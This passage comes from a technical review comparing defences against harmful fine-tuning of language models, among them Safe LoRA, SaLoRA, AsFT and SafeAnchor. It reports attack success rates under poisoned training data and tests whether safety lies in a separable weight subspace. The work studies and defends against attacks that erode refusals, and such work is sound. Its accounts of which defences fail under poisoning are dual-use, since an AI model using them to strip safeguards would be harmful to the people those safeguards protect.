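SaLoRA does much better than Safe LoRA in all eight comparisons, but its subspace came from the same prompt list as the test, while Safe LoRA used no harmful prompts. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also differ in the source of the subspace and in access to prompts very similar to those in the test.

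How a method uses those prompts evidently matters too. Li and colleagues gave the same prompts to InferAligner, which adjusts a model's activations while it answers. After rank-16 training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful rate was 13.5% with InferAligner, compared with 15.7% for Safe LoRA and 3.5% for SaLoRA.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Safe LoRA did worse than even the one-sentence reminder in the prompt, with a higher harmful rate at both ranks. Li and colleagues call Safe LoRA unstable because its performance depends on its settings. They don't report its accuracy on the commonsense tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which method better preserves what the adapter learned.

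### Three rounds of fine-tuning

Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested other defences on their sequence of medicine, law and code, applying Safe LoRA's projection after each round. The figures are averages over five runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and higher is better.

| Method | When it acts | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | no defence | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | during training | 48.7 | 60.1 |
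| Safe LoRA | after each round | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Safety examples as 10% of the data | during training | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | during training | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | during training | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Safe LoRA, which projects once after training, scored 12.6 points higher on safety than O-LoRA, which constrains updates during training. O-LoRA protects earlier adapters, none of which contains the original safety training. Constraining updates during training is no advantage if the constraint doesn't protect that safety training.

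Safe LoRA also had the lowest domain score in the table. This fits the quadratic example, since each of Safe LoRA's three projections removes part of the update without letting the optimizer adjust. But SafeAnchor's strict projection alone, which constrains the update during training, had a domain score only half a point higher, though its safety score was 18 points higher. This suggests that the choice of protected directions had more effect than whether the optimizer could compensate.

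SafeAnchor also had safety examples and monitoring prompts, while Safe LoRA had neither. Mixing safety examples into the training data was enough to beat Safe LoRA on both scores. Some of SafeAnchor's lead over Safe LoRA may therefore come from the data, but not all of it, because SafeAnchor also beat the mixed-data baseline by 20 points. The results on Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar, with safety scores of 57.6 for Safe LoRA, 61.2 for mixed data and 82.6 for SafeAnchor.

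### Tests by authors of other methods

Researchers who propose a defence usually find that it beats the alternatives, so results from researchers who propose a different method are useful. However, those researchers may tune these defences less carefully.

SaLoRA did much worse in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. With 5% harmful data, its attack success rate was 40.6% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 54.6% on Gemma-3-4B-it, where plain LoRA's was 48.9%. Entesari and Fazlyab's result on heavily poisoned data is similar. One would expect both results if the model learns the harmful behavior through the unprotected directions.

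Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built SaLoRA's subspace from only 64 safety examples, compared with about 300 in the original work, so a poorer subspace could also explain SaLoRA's weakness. GuardSpace also did badly with too few prompts. With enough prompts, its input-side constraint withstood poison ratios up to 0.2, so not every constraint during training has the same weakness.

AsFT kept models safe in an October 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues, but it reduced accuracy much more than Yang and colleagues reported. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six models on mathematics without adding harmful data. They then tested the models with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and measured attack success by checking responses for refusal phrases. Their baselines include SafeDelta, a post-hoc method that keeps selected parts of the weight change and then corrects for the remaining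 safety loss. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | AsFT | SafeDelta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 / 41.2 | 5.3 / 19.7 | 5.6 / 19.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 / 45.9 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 1.0 / 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7 / 21.5 | 7.1 / 7.8 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 / 12.1 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 4.6 / 1.2 |
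| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 / 67.3 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 3.8 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 5.4 / 69.8 | 4.8 / 36.6 | 4.5 / 64.4 |

On the two Llama-2 models, AsFT and SafeDelta gave nearly identical results even though AsFT acts during training and SafeDelta afterwards, probably because both left the models close to their original state. That would support the suspicion that AsFT's penalty mainly limits the size of the update. Results for the models before fine-tuning would settle whether this explanation is correct, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

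Gemma doesn't fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured Gemma-2-9B-It at 77.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so an unchanged model should have scored far above 36.6%. The penalty, or the settings used with it, seems to have damaged the model. Kim and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method to balance safety and accuracy, but a better penalty strength might have preserved more accuracy. Yang and colleagues' own GSM8K results fell sharply at ten times the default strength.

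In their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning on the same set of models. They found that how well a defence works depends on both the model's architecture and its existing alignment.

### One method, very different results

Safe LoRA has been tested in enough papers to show how strongly a defence's measured benefit depends on the experiment. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

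| Tested by | Model and training data | Judge | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | refusal phrases | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca, rank 16 | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News, $p = 0.1$ | BeaverTails model | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K, $p = 0.1$ | BeaverTails model | 56.0 | 36.0 |
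| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $p = 0.05$ | refusal phrases | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-it, $p = 0.05$ | refusal phrases | 48.9 | 4.0 |

The first two rows use the same model and the same instruction data, yet Safe LoRA removed over 90% of the successful attacks in one and about a third in the other. The two studies used different judges and trained differently. Hsu and colleagues trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, and Li and colleagues trained for one epoch at 0.0002. The number of projected matrices could matter as much as either difference. When Hsu and colleagues compared forms of the projector on Alpaca, they reported a harmfulness score of 1.05 and an MT-Bench score of 6.35, close to the original model's. In their main Alpaca result, the scores were 1.09 and 5.62. They probably projected more matrices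 when comparing projectors than in the main experiment.

Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Guo, Wu and Yiu averaged five runs, and the main differences they found are many times larger than the spread between runs. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used one random seed. Yang and colleagues give no spread for the poison-ratio results, so the jump at $p = 0.2$ could come from one unlucky run.

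The models are also small and mostly old. Three of the comparisons rely mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. No comparison in this section includes a model above 13 billion parameters. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect their method to transfer to larger models but note that the number of safety directions may change.

### What each method requires

The methods differ more predictably in what they require than in how well they perform.

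| Method | Base checkpoint | Safety data | Control of training | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | yes | none | no | 0.0086 seconds per matrix to build $C$ |
| CSULoRA | yes | none | no | a low-rank decomposition of each $V$ |
| AsFT | yes | none | yes | 7.5% more time with full fine-tuning |
| SaLoRA | no | about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers | yes | about 5% more time |
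| SafeAnchor | no | 500 examples and 200 monitoring prompts | yes | 17.8% more time per step, plus about 17 minutes per domain |

Someone who downloads a finished adapter can use only the post-hoc methods, and only if the developer has published both the base and aligned checkpoints. These methods also take less compute to tune. A user can try ten thresholds on the same adapter and test each result, whereas trying ten penalty strengths with AsFT means training ten adapters. Choosing a threshold requires some harmful test prompts, so Safe LoRA needs no safety data only when the default threshold works.

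Someone training their own adapter on trusted data can use any of these methods. If no base model has been published, they can still use SaLoRA or GuardSpace. None of these constraints can stop a person who has the weights and wants a harmful model, since that person can train without them.

Companies that fine-tune models for customers have the most freedom. They control the training run even when customers supply the data, can collect safety examples, and may hold an unpublished base checkpoint. Customers also can't easily circumvent a projector they can't see, particularly if it is built from private prompts.

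Such a company doesn't have to constrain the weights at all. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SafeHold, which adds two loss terms that act on the model's answers to eight fixed harmful prompts. One keeps the probabilities for the first token close to those of the aligned model, and the other trains a complete refusal. The second term addresses a problem they observed after harmful fine-tuning, where a model begins with a refusal and then supplies harmful content. One model did this in 22 of 32 answers, even though it gave refusal openings a probability above 0.9.

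Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and had a DeepSeek model judge answers to requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SafeHold. They did not test AsFT, SaLoRA or Safe LoRA, so their results don't show how SafeHold compares with subspace constraints. The drop in attack success shows that a provider can recover much of a model's safety, even after training on only harmful examples, without first finding where safety lies in the weights.

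## Whether safety occupies a subspace of its own

Unlike loss terms that act on the model's answers, subspace constraints work only if safety-relevant weight changes concentrate in a few directions. A constraint that keeps updates out of those directions also assumes that useful learning can avoid them, while one that keeps updates within the alignment subspace assumes that useful learning fits there and harmful learning doesn't. The evidence for concentration is reasonably good, but the evidence that safety separates cleanly from other learning is much weaker.

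### Evidence that a few directions are enough

A small change to the weights can add or restore refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from refusal examples lie in a low-rank subspace, and that different examples move the weights in nearly the same direction. One general refusal example therefore gives almost the same update direction as a whole batch.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model learned to refuse harmful requests through rank-1 adapters, with little loss of reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning on refusals produced weight changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Learning to refuse therefore seems to require changes in only a few directions, although full fine-tuning changes many more.

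However, even if one small change produces refusals, other changes might too, so protecting the directions used by that one change may not protect safety. Harm is not confined to a few directions either, since Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that harmful training succeeded in every arbitrary subspace they tried.

### How harmless training can drift into sensitive directions

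Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions, because an unrelated update should mostly miss them by chance. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakening to the curvature of the task loss, which can steer training into directions it initially avoided.

For example, let $x$ be a coordinate that the task needs and $s$ one that safety depends on. Both start at zero, and the task loss is

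$$L(x, s) = -x + c\,x s$$

The gradient with respect to $s$ is $cx$, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only $x$. As $x$ grows, this gradient grows too, and $s$ starts to change. After a short time $t$ of gradient descent with very small steps, $x \approx t$ and $s \approx -ct^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, it is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16.

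Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions: safety lies in a few sharply curved directions, the task gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature couples the two.

They argue that null-space projections address only the start of training and so miss this effect. This is a good objection to relying on the initial gradient, but a hard constraint applied at every step would hold $s$ at zero in the example and prevent the drift. Such a constraint can still fail if it protects the wrong directions, or if the sensitive directions change as the rest of the model changes.

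### Testing the directions of V

Ponkshe and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether the main directions of $V$ separate safe from harmful learning. They used the base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They used full fine-tuning, not LoRA, to train each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, and on a mixture of maths with 20% harmful data. They then either kept only the part of each finished update that lay in the top $k$ output directions of $V$ or removed that part, added the result back to the aligned weights, and tested the model. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by having GPT-4o mini grade answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

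The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update survives an inside projection:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the top directions with two controls of the same dimension. One used a random selection of $V$'s singular directions, and the other used the directions of a random matrix. All three subspaces kept about the same share of the update, whether the training data was useful or harmful. The comparison therefore changes the direction of the projected update while keeping its size roughly constant.

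The table shows what happened when they kept half of the directions. The random column uses the random matrix.

| Model | Accuracy before / after training (%) | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness before / after training | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 / 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 / 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
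| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 / 81 | 76 | 75 | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 / 36 | 25 | 22 | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 / 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top directions of $V$ strengthened both kinds of learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, and that the directions do not represent safety.

They describe the effect on useful and harmful learning as equal, but it looks larger for harm. Averaged over the five models, the top half kept 47% of the accuracy gain and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random half kept 35% and 30%. The accuracy differences are only one to three percentage points, so this imbalance could be noise. If it is real, it is a problem for inside constraints, because the supposedly safe subspace would carry more harm than a random one.

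Projecting the update onto very few directions removes nearly all of the added harm, but it also removes most or all of the learning. With 1% of the directions, Llama-2 7B's harmfulness fell from 3.41 to 1.81, close to its original 1.74, and with a random 1% it fell to 1.77. Maths training raised accuracy from 20% to 30% without projection, but only to 21% and 20% respectively under the same two projections. Either projection could therefore be mistaken for a successful defence if only harmfulness were measured.

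"Half" here means half of a matrix's maximum rank. In Llama-2 7B, the tall feed-forward matrices have 11,008 outputs but a maximum rank of 4,096, so 99% of the directions span only 37% of the output space. This may be why keeping 99% of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.15, compared with 3.41 for the whole update.

### Removing directions from a mixed update

An outside projection would be useful if it could remove harm from an update trained on mixed data while keeping the update's gains in maths. Ponkshe and colleagues report that removing the top directions of $V$ had no selective effect on harm, since accuracy and harmfulness fell at similar rates. Accuracy also fell faster than when they removed random directions.

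These removal results appear only as graphs. The text describes the tables for mixed data as showing removal, but the captions describe projection onto the top directions, and the numbers fit the captions. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness is 1.59 at a fraction of 1% and 1.92 at 99%, compared with 1.55 before fine-tuning and 2.16 after it. Removing 1% of the directions should have left the score near 2.16, so the tables almost certainly show projection onto the top directions.

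On that reading, the tables show a smaller difference between top and random directions than the experiments on pure data did. For Llama-2 7B, the top half and the random half both gave 25% accuracy and a harmfulness of 2.15. For Llama-3.2 1B, the top half gave lower harmfulness than the random half (3.05 vs. 3.19) and higher accuracy (25% vs. 22%). For the three Qwen models, the top half gave harmfulness 0.11 or 0.12 higher than the random half, and accuracy within one point of it.

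### Do harmful and alignment updates share directions?

Some subspace other than the top directions of $V$ might still contain the changes relevant to safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main output directions of different updates. For each update, they kept enough directions to account for a chosen share of its squared norm. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors spanning two such subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$, the overlap is

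$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$. The floor and a wall of a room share one direction out of two, so their overlap is 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes in three dimensions.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If one subspace governed safety, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap strongly, because they change safety in opposite ways. But the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model.

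Part of this pattern may come from the training procedure. The maths and harmful runs shared a starting checkpoint, optimizer and settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. Harmful fine-tuning may also break refusals without reversing what alignment training did. That would still be evidence against protecting $V$, but it wouldn't rule out protecting a subspace derived from another source.

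### Does it matter that V contains more than safety?

$V$ includes all the chat training, so its main directions may have little to do with safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained the base versions of Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B for safety and used the resulting weight differences in place of $V$. The overall pattern was the same. The overlap test gave an even stranger result, with the safety update overlapping much more with the maths update than with the harmful one.

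This safety training, however, lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's chat version scored 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the score to just 3.84. Keeping only the top half of that update gave 3.70, and keeping a random half gave 3.68. Because the safety training had so little effect to undo, these results are a weak test of whether safety occupies its own subspace.

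Ponkshe and colleagues also found the same pattern after training Llama-3.2 1B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and when they projected individual layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady under every projection, so the changes in harmfulness did not come from the models becoming less capable or overcautious.

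### How far the result reaches

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that updates along the main output directions of $V$ are safe. They also cast doubt on post-hoc methods such as Safe LoRA, although Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test its threshold or its reweighting of directions.

These findings are weaker evidence about constraints applied during training, where the optimizer can compensate in other directions. This compensation might reduce the loss of accuracy, but it might also restore harmful behavior.

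The experiments used full fine-tuning, whose updates can spread over thousands of output directions. This helps explain why any subspace keeps a share of the update proportional to its dimension. A rank-8 adapter writes to only eight directions per matrix, and these might overlap with the top directions of $V$ much more, or much less, than expected by chance. The projections also act only on the output side, so they don't test input-side constraints such as GuardSpace's.

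An outside constraint needs only directions that matter for refusals and that the task can do without, even if those directions aren't devoted to safety. If safety and maths both use a direction, protecting it can preserve refusals but reduce accuracy in maths. Entanglement therefore implies a trade-off, but its size depends on the task and on which other updates the optimizer can make.

### Harmful prompts and shared activations

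Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in activations. They ran three versions of each model on 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. At each layer they recorded the activation for the last generated token, then measured how much the sets' main directions overlapped. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the maths prompts. Using early tokens instead, or replacing the maths prompts with harmless ones from a refusal dataset, led to the same conclusion.

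This test could miss a small but decisive difference. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each use 51 directions and share 50 of them. Their overlap is 50/51, or 98%, even if refusal depends only on the directions they don't share.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction in a model's activations whose removal stops the model from refusing. They dispute the stronger claim that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

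The test also differs from SaLoRA's construction, which takes its directions from the outputs of individual weight matrices on harmful prompts with safe answers. SaLoRA can preserve refusals even if ordinary prompts use the same directions, but the overlap helps explain why its projector made training on commonsense questions harder.

### Safety training with adapters

Safety may be easier to separate if the developer adds it with an adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that safety training with LoRA produced updates nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, while full training did not.

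The safety adapters also damaged other abilities less than full training did. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on refusals with LoRA lowered the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test from 40.1% to 7.8% and the maths score from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full training on the same data lowered the attack success rate to 0.05% and the maths score to 60.4%. Adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did and weakened general performance more.

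The near-orthogonality is not very surprising, because random directions in a space this large are also nearly orthogonal. The similarity score is the largest absolute cosine between any of the update's top eight input directions and any of the original weights' top eight. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 random cosines is typically about 0.04, and the largest across all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 0.06. The reported scores for LoRA, typically below 0.1, are not far above these values. The scores above 0.4 for full training are more informative, because they show that full training strongly affects directions the model already uses.

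The comparison also doesn't measure overlap between safety and a user's task. Two adapters can both be orthogonal to the original weights' main directions and still overlap with each other. So this work supports adding safety as a separate adapter, but it doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who studied published chat models and full fine-tuning.

The theory in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* assumes that safety and the ability to be preserved use orthogonal input subspaces, so it too leaves open whether they do. LoRA's advantage also disappeared in the paper's experiment on safety training for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model.

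### Changing the basis before freezing

Kim and colleagues accept that safety and task learning are entangled in the ordinary weights. In WSR-Tune, they try to reduce the entanglement by expressing the weights in different coordinates before deciding what to freeze.

For each weight matrix, they record the inputs $H$ on harmful prompts paired with refusals and decompose $HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the main input directions on this data. They rewrite the weights as $\widetilde W = WU$ and, as described earlier, freeze the entries that matter most to the loss on safety data.

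Suppose one row of weights is $(w_1, w_2)$ and the typical harmful input is $(3, 4)$. The output is $3w_1 + 4w_2$, so if only $w_2$ is frozen, training can still change the output through $w_1$. Fixing the output requires freezing both weights. In the new coordinates, the basis vectors are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Freezing the coefficient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ is enough to fix the output on the harmful input, because the other vector contributes $0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 4 = 0$. The other coefficient can still be trained for the task.

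Their freezing experiment on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, mentioned earlier, also covered smaller shares of the original weights. With nothing frozen, average harmfulness was 53.8.

| Share frozen | Ordinary coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| 30% | 21.4 | not reported |
| 50% | 18.4 | not reported |

Freezing 10% in the new basis worked better than freezing 50% in the ordinary basis, and much better than freezing 10% in the ordinary basis. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracies for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each choice restricted learning.

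Their ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they trained on GSM8K, found a much smaller benefit from the basis.

| Method | Average attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freezing important weights, ordinary coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Freezing important coefficients, new coordinates | 6.9 | 39.0 |

Most of the improvement here comes from choosing what to freeze by its importance to safety. The new basis lowered attack success by another 2.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Some of this change could be noise. In another test, reordering a matrix's outputs and flipping some of their signs raised attack success by 1.5 points, from 6.9% to 8.4%, even though this should make no difference to the method in exact arithmetic.

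Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the frozen coefficients were by calculating the share of squared activation size on new examples that lay in the protected directions. In ordinary coordinates, the share was 32.1% for safety examples and 28.7% for maths, a ratio of 1.12. In the new coordinates, it was 53.0% for safety and 35.9% for maths, a ratio of 1.48. The new basis makes protection more specific to safety, but more than a third of the squared activation size for maths still lies in the protected directions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete.

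Their adapter version is less clearly better than other methods. After maths training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain LoRA had an average attack success of 5.8% and an accuracy of 25.3%, compared with 4.2% and 24.0% for their method, 3.9% and 22.0% for Safe LoRA, and 6.6% and 23.2% for SaLoRA. Their method kept more accuracy than Safe LoRA at a similar level of safety, while SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on both measures.

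### Separating direction from size

To show that a safety subspace matters, an experiment has to compare it with a constraint that restricts the update equally but ignores safety. For post-hoc projection, a simple comparison is between $P\Delta W$ and the whole update scaled down to the same norm:

$$c\,\Delta W, \qquad c = \frac{\|P\Delta W\|_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F}$$

If the projection keeps half of the squared norm, the scaling factor $c$ is about 0.71. If the projected and scaled versions refuse equally often and do the task equally well, the choice of directions has added nothing. Scaling each matrix separately would also rule out the possibility that projection helps only by shrinking certain layers.

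Random subspaces like those Ponkshe and colleagues used are another control, because they remove directions from the update as well as reducing its size. Several independent draws of the subspace would show how much the results vary by chance.

For training-time constraints, the final norms have to match as well as the dimensions. The most useful comparison depends on the method:

| Method | Control |
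|---|---|
| AsFT | a penalty on the whole update, with its strength chosen to give the same final norm |
| SaLoRA | protecting the 32 largest output directions on harmless text |
| GuardSpace | a null space built from the same number of harmless prompts |
| WSR-Tune | a random input basis, with the same share of coefficients frozen by the same importance rule |

For SaLoRA, 32 random directions would be too weak a control, because removing them barely changes an update. Using the largest directions on harmless text would test whether the benefit comes from protecting safety directions in particular or any directions that the layer uses heavily. The AsFT control would test the shrinkage explanation, which the reversed penalty in AsFT could not rule out.

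Updates with equal norms can affect the model differently. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, LoRA safety training changed the weights in most layers more than full training did, yet it changed activations on harmless prompts less. A careful comparison would therefore also match how much each update changes the model's answers to harmless requests, or plot refusals against task accuracy over a range of constraint strengths.
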